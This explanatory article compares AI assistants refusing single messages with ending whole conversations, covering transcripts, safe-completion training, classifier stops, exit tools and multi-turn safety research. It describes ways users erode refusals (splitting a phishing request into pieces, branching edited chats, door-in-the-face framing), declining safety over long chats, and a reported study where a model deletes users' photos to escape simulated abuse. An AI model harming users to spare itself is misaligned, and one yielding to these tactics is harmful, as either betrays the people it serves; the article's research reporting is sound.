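# Ending a conversation versus refusing a single message in AI assistants

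## What is the difference between refusing a message and ending a conversation?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers written messages. Its answers come from a large language model, which is software that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon.

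An AI assistant refuses a message when it declines all or part of a request but leaves the chat open. In a few products it can also end the conversation, after which nobody can add a message to that chat. Ending a conversation is fairly new and much rarer than refusing. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) lists three products whose model could break off contact with a user: Microsoft's Bing Chat, a personal-growth app called Auren/Seren, and Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The paper calls a model's choice to leave "bailing". An exit option is any means of leaving that a developer gives a model.

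### The transcript

Refusing a message and ending a conversation have very different effects because of how a chat works. A language model keeps no memory of a user from one message to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the application adds it to the end of the conversation so far and sends all of it to the model. The model reads this text and writes a reply, which the application stores with the rest. A user message and its reply make up a turn, and the accumulated text is the transcript. At the tenth turn, the model reads all nine previous turns again.

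*Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own products on Claude, calls this arrangement "stateless". It also explains that the earlier replies in a transcript don't have to be Claude's. A developer can write one and insert it, and Claude will continue from there.

Some features make this slightly more complicated. Anthropic is testing "message threads", in which its servers hold the conversation for a short time and the developer sends only the new messages. In long chats on some paid plans, Claude summarises the earlier messages when the text approaches the limit of what it can read at once, so it may be working from a summary of an early turn. Memory and chat search can also bring material from old chats into a new one.

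When a model refuses a request, the request and the refusal both stay in the chat transcript, and the model reads both at the next turn. Suppose a user asks for the full lyrics of a song, gets a refusal, and then asks for just the chorus. Because the first request is still in the transcript, the model can recognise the second as part of it.

Anthropic relies on a refusal staying in the transcript. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions of Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the transcript. The September 2026 version for Claude Fable 5.1 adds a rule that once Claude has declined to reproduce lyrics, it keeps declining narrower or reworded requests for them "for the rest of that conversation". The rule cannot apply beyond that conversation because the transcript of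 a new chat does not contain the earlier refusal.

### The forms a refusal takes

Imagine a user who asks for an email that looks as if it came from a bank and gets people to type in their passwords, and who also wants to know why such emails work. The model could refuse in several ways:

- A flat refusal declines and stops there. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- A partial refusal does the harmless part and leaves out the rest. "These emails work because they combine a sender people trust with a deadline, but I won't write one."
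- A redirecting refusal, or redirection, offers another way to go on. "I won't write that, but I can draft a notice that teaches customers to spot emails like it."
- An unannounced refusal drifts off the request without admitting it. "Banks take many steps to keep their customers safe online."

Ensign and colleagues define a refusal as any reply that fails to comply with what the user intends. This includes replies that deliberately steer the dialogue elsewhere, which are easy to miss.

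OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced another approach in August 2025, called "safe completion". Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a weakness in the older training, which taught a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse outright. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with the older training, about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, using two wordings of the same question. The model gave a full answer with figures when the question was phrased as a dry engineering problem, but flatly refused when the wording was a little more suspicious.

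Safe-completion training teaches the model to judge its reply rather than the request, by whether that reply would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. The model then gives a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. For the bank email, a high-level answer might read: "Such messages usually pair a familiar logo with an urgent deadline, and here is what your staff should look for." GPT-5, which had this training, declined to give specifics when asked the dry version of the pyrotechnics question. It offered instead to draft a checklist of questions for the equipment's vendor and a circuit template with no numbers in it.

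The training signal explains why a model would learn to do this. One score, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reply keeps to the safety policy. Another, *h*, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful it is, and a good alternative or a well-explained refusal counts as help. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

In an invented example, a bare "I can't help with that" is safe (*s* = 1) but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1), so it scores 0.1. A refusal with a good alternative might score 0.6. The finished scam email has *s* = 0, so it scores 0 however well written it is. When the model can't comply, it therefore scores higher by offering an alternative than by only refusing.

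To test the method, OpenAI compared two models whose training differed only in this respect, using roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) and about as safe as the other on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. OpenAI ran and graded the comparison itself, so the results warrant the usual caution. The shift extends beyond OpenAI, and *ALTSTEER (2026)* is part of a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its method keeps the refusal but steers the rest of the reply towards something constructive.

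Under OpenAI's policy, a model should "disengage" if a user states a clear intent to do harm, even when the information requested would otherwise be allowed. Disengaging here means refusing courteously, not ending the conversation, so the user still gets a reply and can write back.

### Refusals that the model does not write

A classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, can also decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, an application may then receive an empty reply with the status "refusal" and, usually, a label for the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. Legitimate work in those fields sometimes triggers the classifiers too. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model often takes over and answers in the same chat, with a notice, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If the user has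 turned this switching off, the chat pauses until they edit the message or pick another model.

These classifiers check everything the model reads, including earlier messages, files and search results. A flagged request that stays in the transcript can trigger them again at the next turn, even if the new message is harmless. Anthropic tells developers who receive such a refusal to remove or rephrase the turn that caused it, or to clear the history, and warns that they will otherwise keep getting refusals.

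A chat in that condition is technically open but stuck. This is about as close as a refusal gets to ending a conversation, though removing one turn from the chat lets it continue.

### What ending a chat does

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. It did so mainly because models might have a welfare worth protecting, a possibility it calls highly uncertain. Claude ends a chat by calling a software tool. It may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks. If the user asks, Claude first checks that they understand the closure is permanent.

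Once Claude has used the tool, the user can't send another message in that thread. A bar at the bottom of the screen reads "Chat ended by Claude", next to buttons for starting a new chat and giving feedback. The user's other chats are unaffected, and they can start a new one immediately.

The user can also go back to an earlier message in the closed thread and edit it. This creates a branch, a new version of the conversation that starts from the edited message. Anthropic kept this option so that people would not lose long-running conversations that mattered to them. Someone who has spent weeks planning a novel in one chat can return to a point before things went wrong and continue from there. Because the branch leaves out everything that followed the edited message, it also helps anyone trying to wear the model down.

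A refusal is a reply that stays in the conversation, where the model reads it again at the next turn. The user can argue with it, explain a misunderstanding or ask for less. If Claude ends the conversation, that thread has no next turn. A user who thinks Claude got it wrong can complain to Anthropic through the feedback button, but can't explain themselves to the model in that thread.

Bing Chat ended conversations either through an automated classifier or because it was instructed to stop when a conversation turned confrontational. Ensign and colleagues note that users complained it did this too often.

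### Sanctions on the account

Ending a chat does not affect the user's account. An account sanction is a warning, limit, suspension or ban that applies across all of a user's chats, and the company usually imposes it. The distinction came into question in October 2026, when Anthropic added a rule to its usage policy against repeated and purposeless cruelty towards its models. The rule takes effect on 12 November, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το ΑΙ «πατάει πόδι»*, a Greek news report.

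Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that ending the chat is the primary means of enforcement and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (Nautilus, 2026) adds that Anthropic keeps the legal option of closing an account if the abuse continues. These accounts are compatible, since Anthropic seems to have kept a general power to close accounts without committing to use it for this offence. Gazzetta.gr also describes the consequences of repeated breaches as unclear.

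Companies can let the model decide whether to block a user. In Auren/Seren, which runs on Claude, the model can block a user for as long as it chooses, even permanently, although Ensign and colleagues report that permanent blocks mostly follow abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service.

| Level | Who decides | What the user loses | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn (refusal) | The model, or a classifier | All or part of one answer | The request and the refusal, in that chat's transcript |
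| Conversation (ending) | The model, within the developer's rules, or at the user's request | The ability to add messages to that thread | The old thread, which the user can branch; a new chat starts with an empty transcript, apart from anything that memory or chat search brings in |
| Account (sanction) | Usually the company; in Auren/Seren, the model | Some or all access, in every chat | The sanction itself, which follows the user into any new chat |

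The levels are connected. Anthropic says it is building "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards, so a user's standing may affect whether a classifier stops a single request.

### One exchange through all three levels

Suppose a user called Tom asks Claude to write the bank email described earlier. Claude declines and offers a notice that would help customers recognise such emails. Tom replies that he needs the email for staff training. Claude still doesn't write a message that someone could send, but it continues to help by explaining the usual warning signs.

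He then asks for only the subject line, and after that for only the sentence with the link. Each request looks small by itself, but Claude can see the original request earlier in the conversation and declines both. Tom switches to insults, ending each of his next several messages with the same demand. Claude tries again to redirect him, then warns him that it may end the chat. When he sends another insult, Claude ends the chat.

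Tom can no longer send messages in the conversation Claude ended, but his other chats still work, including one from last week in which Claude was helping him with his tax return. If he opens a new chat and asks for a polite reminder from a bank to confirm some account details, Claude may see only that request. If he edits his second message in the ended conversation, he gets a new branch that doesn't include his insults.

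None of this has affected his account. But if Anthropic noticed him making the same attempt in dozens of chats and suspended him, he would lose the new chat, the branch and the tax return all at once.

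## How does a model end a conversation, technically?

A language model only writes text, so it can't close a chat directly. When Claude ended Tom's chat, the model wrote a short command in a fixed format, and the software around the model carried it out. Developers call this tool calling. They give the model a description of a function in their program, such as a weather lookup, and the model can then write a command to run it.

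### The tool call, step by step

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers, shows the procedure with a weather lookup. A tool that ends chats can follow the same steps:

1. The application sends the model the transcript and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a note of the information it needs. The weather tool needs a place name, while an ending tool might need nothing.
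2. The model reads all of this and writes a reply. Usually the reply is an ordinary answer, which reaches the application with the label "end_turn". If the model uses a tool, the reply contains a block with the tool's name and an ID, and the label is "tool_use".
3. The application sees the label and runs the function that the block names. For an ending tool, this function marks the thread as closed, and the application stops accepting messages in it.
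4. After a weather lookup, the application would add the result to the transcript and send everything back so that the model could finish its answer. After an ending, it can simply stop.

According to Ensign and colleagues, the tool that Claude Opus 4 used to end conversations in the summer of 2025 was called "end_conversation". It was described to the model in two sentences as a tool that closes the conversation and prevents further messages. The rules on when to use it came from Anthropic as additional information.

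A reply can contain both text and a tool call, so a model can explain itself or say goodbye before the conversation ends. In a demonstration Anthropic published, Claude thanks the user and says it is about to use the tool, and then a notice appears that the conversation has ended.

The call can also fail if the model reaches the developer's maximum reply length while writing it. The application then receives an incomplete block, and Anthropic tells developers to send the request again with a higher limit.

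### Where the lock is

The application locks an ended chat. The model is unchanged and would answer the next message if it received one. The developer controls the transcript, so they could delete the tool call, add the user's next message and get an ordinary reply.

In their experiments, Ensign and colleagues gave models a tool for leaving the conversation, but using it only recorded the call and did not lock the conversation. They told the models in the tool's description that using it would not affect the current conversation.

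A developer who builds on the bare model therefore has to define the tool, write the function that locks the thread, and decide what the user sees afterwards. The lock should be on the developer's server, since a user can get round one that only hides the message box in their browser. The developer also has to write the rules for using the tool, because the standing instructions Anthropic gives Claude in its own web and mobile apps do not apply when a developer reaches the model through its programming interface.

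Since the lock is ordinary software, it doesn't have to be permanent or cover only one thread. In Auren/Seren, for example, a block covers all of a user's chats and gets longer after repeated or very serious abuse. Ensign and colleagues suggest two milder designs. One is a timeout on a single chat. The other keeps the chat open but lets the model decline to reply, so it can start answering again if the user calms down or changes the subject.

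### Three ways to offer an exit

Ensign and colleagues wanted to compare many models, some of which had no training in tool use, so they tested two other exit options alongside the tool.

In one study, researchers gave models a tool for leaving a conversation and told them they could use it to "switch to a new interaction" and have their context cleared. The researchers avoided the phrase "end the conversation" because they thought it might discourage models from using the tool. When they tested the harsher wording, the results were mixed, and some models left more often with it.

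A second option was a fixed string. The researchers told the model in the system prompt that it could leave at any time by writing SWITCHCONVERSATION, and software searched each reply for that word. This works with any model that can follow instructions.

In the inserted-question method, the researchers added a temporary message after each reply. The message, presented as a wellbeing check, asked the model whether it wanted to continue or leave. The model answered with one of two symbols. The researchers then deleted the question and the answer so that neither affected the rest of the chat.

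| | Tool | Fixed string | Inserted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Very small | Very small | Substantial: one more answer from the model after each reply |
| Needs a model trained to use tools | Yes | No | No |
| Model may forget it in a long chat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes the system prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can leak into what the user sees | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| False exits | Few | Few | Many |

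A model can overlook the tool or the string even though the application resends the instructions at every turn. The instructions sit at the start of the text, and a model that handles long texts poorly may give them little weight after a hundred messages. This is a problem because a model should end a conversation only after other approaches have failed, and by then the conversation may be long. Anthropic warned in its October 2025 system prompts that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", and it addressed this by adding reminders to the end of the user's message. A developer could mention the tool or the string in such a reminder.

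Leakage into the text a user sees is mostly a problem when the model signals an exit with a string, because the string appears in the middle of the reply. A tool call arrives in its own block, which an application can usually hide, although the model might still discuss the tool in its reasoning. Anthropic's interface lets a developer list strings at which the model must stop writing, and it returns the one the model produced, so detecting an exit is easy in principle. But some of the models that Ensign and colleagues tested wrote variants such as "SwitchCONVERSATION", which a search for the exact string would miss. A conversation could also end by accident if a user learned the string and asked the model to repeat it.

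An exit tool can also affect a model that never uses it. Ensign and colleagues point out that a model with an exit tool in its system prompt might assume it is supposed to leave, and so start ending the chat. They also warn that the tool could lead a model to expect an unpleasant conversation and trust the user less. The inserted question avoids these problems because the model sees nothing about leaving until the question appears.

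Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can also read how likely it was to choose each answer, without asking the question many times and counting. However, some models favour whichever option comes first or last, so the researchers had to ask with the options in both orders.

The most serious fault of inserting a wellbeing check is false exits, in which the model seems to want to leave but has misread the question. Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, appeared to prefer leaving a conversation from WildChat, a collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model had misread the question in 1,852 of them, or 22%. If a user has been asking for translations into French, for example, the model may translate the check as well, so its output is not evidence of whether it wants to leave. Similarly, when a user asks for a summary but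 forgets to attach the document, the model asks for it and then mistakes the inserted question for the document.

Asking the model to confirm its choice caught only three of the false exits, while letting it reason before confirming caught 166. The researchers eventually removed the errors with a classifier that checked, for example, whether the user had just asked for a translation. They considered this good enough for analysis but not for a real product.

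A product could tolerate the extra cost of the question more easily than these errors, which would close the chats of people who had done nothing wrong. A tool is the most practical of the three methods for a model that can use tools, and both Claude and Auren/Seren use one.

The exit option also affects which prompts make a model leave. Ensign and colleagues found that the same model left in response to quite different prompts depending on the option. They suspected that the position of the instructions was responsible, so they moved the text of the inserted question into the system prompt and left only a short pointer to it in the chat. The resulting pattern of exits matched none of the original three. Telling the model in advance that the question would come made little difference. The researchers can't yet explain these results. A developer who tests a model with the inserted question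 therefore can't assume that it will leave the same conversations once it has a tool.

### Stops the model does not choose

A classifier can stop a reply regardless of what the main model would have done. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from two other events. When a classifier intervenes, the reply stops and carries the label "refusal". When Claude itself refuses, the application receives ordinary text, and when a request fails a validation check, the application receives an error code.

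The stop can come before Claude has written anything or partway through an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial answer. The halted reply also counts as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only for errors won't notice it.

A classifier stop does not lock the thread, but the developer has to deal with the flagged turn before the chat can continue. For example, a classifier might flag one question after a student has spent forty turns revising for a biology exam. Claude can still read the rest of the conversation if the developer removes or rewords that turn, but has to start over if the developer clears the whole history. Anthropic permits both, but the sample code in its guide clears everything.

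Anthropic has made these stops less disruptive over time. The September 2025 version of *Handle streaming refusals* told developers that a refusal came without a message for the user, so they had to write their own. By late 2026, a refusal came with an explanation, and Anthropic also recommended sending the request to a different Claude model, which can usually answer it.

Once another model has taken over, Anthropic's servers can send later messages in that conversation straight to it for about an hour. This saves the developer from paying for an attempt that would probably fail. To recognise the conversation, the servers store a kind of fingerprint of its text rather than the messages themselves. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for requests that ask Claude to write out its internal reasoning, and tells developers to change the prompt instead.

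Anthropic charges for some of these refusals even though Claude wrote nothing. The charge applies in three areas where Anthropic says it rarely flags innocent requests: biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does not charge for an early refusal over cybersecurity.

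Users of Claude's own apps have encountered such stops since at least the autumn of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had classifiers to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If they flagged a message, the user got an error. Anthropic acknowledges in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* that the classifiers sometimes flagged legitimate questions, and gives developers the same warning in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*.

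A classifier stop also implies less about the user than the model ending the conversation does, because it can come at the first message, without a warning. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, triggering such a block does not by itself mean that someone has broken the rules.

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* describes an automated monitoring system that can pause or end an agent's chat so that the user can check what the agent has been doing. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files or running programs. The user reads the findings and compares them with the original instructions. In some cases they can then let the chat continue, with the monitoring still on. OpenAI says a stop does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake.

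### Which assistants can end a chat?

In late 2026, Claude appears to be the only major assistant whose model can decide to end a chat. Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don’t be a bully, says Anthropic* and Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* report that the feature has spread from Anthropic's consumer chat apps to Claude Code, its tool for programmers.

It is less clear which current models have the tool. Anthropic originally named Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and has released several generations since. Digital Trends and Tom's Guide refer only to Claude, while CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* associates the feature with Claude Opus. CBS News also asked Anthropic how it would end a conversation under its new rule against cruelty to its models, but Anthropic did not immediately answer.

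No published account describes a model in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or another large assistant that can currently choose to close a chat. OpenAI's monitoring system can end an agent's chat, but the agent does not make that decision. Microsoft's Bing Chat did end conversations in 2023, and Auren/Seren had its blocking tool in 2025. Other small products may well have something similar, since it takes only a tool definition and a lock.

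Anthropic's usage policy prohibits abusing Claude, and it applies to everyone who uses Claude, including through other companies' products. Someone who torments a shop's Claude-based support assistant is breaking the same rule as someone who does it on Claude.ai. But the shop's assistant can end the chat only if the shop, or whoever built the assistant, has given it a way to do so.

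## What does ending a chat achieve that another refusal does not?

A developer who wants a model to end chats has to build the tool, the lock and the rules for using them. Letting the model refuse every time would be simpler. When Tom asked for his bank email in smaller and smaller pieces, Claude declined each one, so he had nothing to send even before the chat closed.

Ending the chat might still help by stopping a conversation that is weakening the model's resistance, showing the user that asking again is pointless, and sparing the model abuse if models have interests. It could also save the operator some computing and flag chats that need review.

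### Refusals in long conversations

Repeated refusal only works if the model refuses every time, and models often become less reliable as a chat goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules.

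*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how far this decline can go. It tested three models that anyone can download, one each from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each model talked to a simulated user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, either medical advice that should come from a clinician or information about building a weapon. A second copy of the same model played the user, so the two sides were equally capable. A safety classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

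Each long chat contained 51 replies from the model, and the researchers generated 2,500 such chats for each model and goal. In a separate experiment, they stopped at the sixth reply, but each side wrote two alternative messages at every step and the researchers followed every resulting branch. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
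|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

As the chats went on, the classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as less harmful, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests the model was responding to more than the latest message. Its earlier concessions were still in the transcript and may have made further ones more likely. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that these concessions were the cause, since chat length and accumulated content grew together. The classifier may also have missed some mild-looking messages that still served the harmful goal.

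These models are fairly small and were tested on two requests with one automated judge, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often a commercial assistant would fail. Each chat also continued after the first unsafe reply. Ending it there would have prevented the later harmful answers but not the first.

The decline can also come much sooner. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user says they intend to treat themselves. The share of replies with unsafe guidance rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 1,789 later became unsafe, 1,565 of them at the second reply.

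Claude's last-resort rule would not have helped in those cases, because these models complied after one follow-up question. Continuing the chat also gave some of them a chance to recover, as 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn were safe again at the third.

Models may be especially bad at continuing to decline. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models on medical questions and then pressed them with wrong suggestions. Larger models were good at defending a correct answer but much worse at sticking to a correct decision not to answer. In three of them, the abstention rate fell by 29.5, 41.5 and 50 percentage points. Abstaining from a medical question isn't the same as refusing a harmful request, but both require the model to keep withholding something the user wants.

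*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) reports a similar decline in chats with simulated children. Telling the models the child's age improved their replies but did not significantly slow the decline.

Developers can reduce the problem by training models to stay reliable in long conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI built a set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide that were especially likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. OpenAI designed and scored the test itself. If the estimate is right, training can correct much of the decline, and the case for ending chats is weaker.

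### When does a limit on attempts help?

Even a small failure rate matters if a user can keep trying. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 1% of attempts, and treat each attempt as independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt to get past a model's refusals has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who makes 50 attempts in one chat has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model ends the chat after ten attempts, that chance is about 10%. But a user who opens four more chats and makes ten attempts in each is back to about 40%. Under these assumptions, ending the chat only delays the user by the time it takes to start new ones.

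The result changes if the model gets worse as the chat gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the failure rate is 1% for each of the first ten attempts and 3% for each one after that. Fifty attempts in a single chat then have about a 73% chance of at least one success, while five chats of ten attempts still have about a 40% chance. The argument for ending chats depends on it being easier to make a model fail in one long chat than in several short ones, and the experiments on long conversations suggest that this is often true.

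### What a new chat leaves out

Starting a new chat removes the earlier pressure from the model's context, but it also removes the earlier refusals and anything the user revealed about their intentions. Resetting the transcript, which Anthropic suggests to developers after a classifier stop, can therefore reduce safety.

An earlier refusal does not affect every model in the same way. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models with 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about some type of institution. The user either asked the question directly or first made a much larger demand, such as a ranking of every institution of that type, and asked the question after the model refused.

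Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller question 29.3% of the time when asked directly, but 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger demand. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Its earlier refusal seems to have made it much less likely to answer, so a user who wanted an answer would have had a better chance in a new chat.

These requests were mild. When Jordan repeated the test with requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, no model complied significantly more often, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Jordan also cites an observational study of jailbreak attempts, in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. Part of that drop may occur because models are likely to refuse the most obviously harmful requests at the start and keep refusing them. Still, for requests that could cause real harm, there is some reason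 to keep the refusal in the model's context.

OpenAI has been training ChatGPT to make more use of what came earlier in a conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe responses in the company's tests of long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI published these gains without the starting rates, so we can't tell how many failures remain.

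The same update introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry a serious concern from one chat into another for a limited time. In tests across separate chats, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Notes like these could make ending a chat more useful, because the next chat would begin without the pressure but with a record of what the user had wanted. OpenAI currently uses them only for self-harm and harm to others, so they would not cover Tom's bank email.

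Ending chats also cannot fully solve the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, because some of the most worrying failures happen with people in crisis. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The person in OpenAI's hotline example needs the model to keep giving good replies, however long the conversation gets.

### What the user learns from an ending

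A refusal can leave a user thinking that a different wording might work. Ending the chat removes the message box, which makes it obvious that no wording will work there. This advantage seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how people react, and most of the available evidence is about something slightly different.

A model that has no way to lock a chat can still say it is leaving. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks, such as coding or planning, while a scripted user became increasingly abusive over five turns. They ran 48 conversations with each model. At the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in half of its conversations that it would not continue, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 31%. Four other models never did: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

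In four conversations with other models, the model announced that it was leaving with one turn left. The researchers sent the last abusive message anyway, and the model repeated that it would not continue in only one of the four conversations. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an announced ending, unlike a lock, depends on what the model says next.

The study did not measure how users felt about this. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people about refusals after each had gone through 18 interactions with an AI system that refused often, rarely or never. Participants liked refusals least, even though they recognised that false answers were less accurate. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent.

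These refusals were about missing or conflicting information rather than safety, and nobody in the experiment had a chat closed. The findings still suggest that repeated refusals have their own downside. By the tenth refusal, another careful explanation may do little to help the user.

The finality of ending a chat can also hurt people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed discussions of lost AI companions in five Reddit communities and found that people's reactions depended partly on whether the loss seemed permanent and who had caused it. The paper recommends that companies give people explicit closure instead of leaving them unsure what has happened. Few people are as attached to a homework assistant, but someone who has talked to the same chat every evening for months might react similarly.

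Some hostile users give up even if the chat stays open. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments, and 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, including attempts to jailbreak the bot. The bots usually stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection. This sometimes turned the conversation around, but in many other cases the participant stopped replying.

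Hostility also fell when the researchers changed how the bots talked, from 29% of conversations in the first wave of the study to 11% afterward. Developers might therefore avoid ending many chats by improving the bot's earlier replies.

### Sparing the model

Anthropic's main stated reason for letting Claude end chats is that Claude may have welfare worth protecting. If so, another refusal does not help much, because Claude still has to read and answer the next abusive message.

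Anthropic added the ability to end chats partly because of pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic describes as "a pattern of apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to end harmful exchanges when it could. It mostly did so when users persisted after repeated refusals and attempts at redirection, which is the situation the last-resort rule covers. Anthropic regards the ability as a precaution with little downside.

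If models have no interests, this benefit is zero. A related argument does not depend on whether they do. Ensign and colleagues speculate that AI systems may be more likely to "act out" in situations that conflict with their preferences, and that this could matter more as they gain the ability to act on their own.

In a September 2026 preprint described by Nautilus, Cameron Berg of the research institute Reciprocal and colleagues found that at least one model would do its users minor harm, such as deleting photos, if this ended a simulated state of pain or abuse. If that result holds up, letting a model end a chat might be useful as a safety measure, though no one has yet shown that this reduces such behaviour in ordinary chats.

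### Cost and a signal for the operator

Ending a long argument saves computation, because the application sends the whole transcript to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 300 words, the model reads about 15,000 words at the fiftieth turn and more than 380,000 over the whole chat. If the chat had ended at the tenth turn, the total would have been 16,500.

The saving disappears if the user continues in new chats. It would also be tiny across a whole service, because Anthropic expects chats to be ended only in extreme cases. Exits save more when a model is working alone. Ensign and colleagues cite earlier research in which an exit option cut computing costs by stopping agents that had already failed at their task.

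Ending a chat also leaves a clear record. An assistant may refuse thousands of requests a day, many for harmless reasons, so finding the troubling ones would take a lot of work. Endings are rare, and the operator's software can log each one. Staff could review these chats to find abusive users or chats the model closed by mistake. Anthropic asks users to report surprising endings, which gives it some information about such mistakes.

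An operator can get a signal of harmful intent without ending the chat. OpenAI routes the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the threat is imminent and serious, the company may also contact the police. Salmani and Lewis suggest that safeguards should add up risk over a conversation and step in more strongly when someone keeps pursuing the same harmful goal. Ending the chat is one way to step in, and stricter screening of later replies is another.

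### The case for leaving the chat open

As long as the model keeps refusing, the user gets nothing harmful, so ending the chat adds no protection at that turn. It helps by preventing the model from giving in later. It is unlikely to repair a failure that has already begun, because in Claude's design the same model decides whether to refuse and whether to end the chat. A model that has been persuaded that a harmful request is reasonable has no obvious reason to end the chat.

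A separate classifier could decide whether to end the chat, since it would not have taken part in the argument. But it would also end some chats by mistake.

Keeping the chat open also gives the user a chance to ask for something acceptable. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models complied every time with 263 of the rewritten requests. A user who has just been refused may be able to get a useful answer by rewording the request, but can't do so in the same thread if the chat closes.

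People who are rude may still need help with their task. The tasks in the abuse experiment were harmless throughout, and some models kept working on them. At the final turn, Guey and colleagues found some task-related work in 44 of Grok 4.5's 48 replies and 38 of GPT-5.5's, and both models objected to the user's tone in three-quarters of their replies.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 offered further help in every final reply, but Opus 4.8 did some work on the task in only eight of them and Fable 5 in only seven. Someone swearing because their code still doesn't run would probably prefer an assistant that objects to the swearing and fixes the code. Ending the chat would also take away the earlier attempts and explanations until the user edited an old message to recover part of the thread.

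### Silence as a middle course

Ensign and colleagues propose, but did not test, a milder design in which the model stays in the chat and leaves a message unanswered.

Developers could fairly easily give the model a "no reply" tool, and the application would show the user a short notice instead of an answer. If Tom demanded the link sentence for the fifth time, he would see only the notice. If he then asked how banks investigate fraud, Claude could answer in the same chat.

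Silence would achieve some of what ending the chat does. While silent, the model could not make a concession, and Tom would have no new refusal to pick apart. The operator could count silences as easily as endings. But the application would still have to send the model each new message, so silence would spare the model less and save less computing than ending the chat.

The user's pressure would also stay in the transcript unless the application left out the unanswered messages. But then the model would lose the evidence of what the user had been trying to get.

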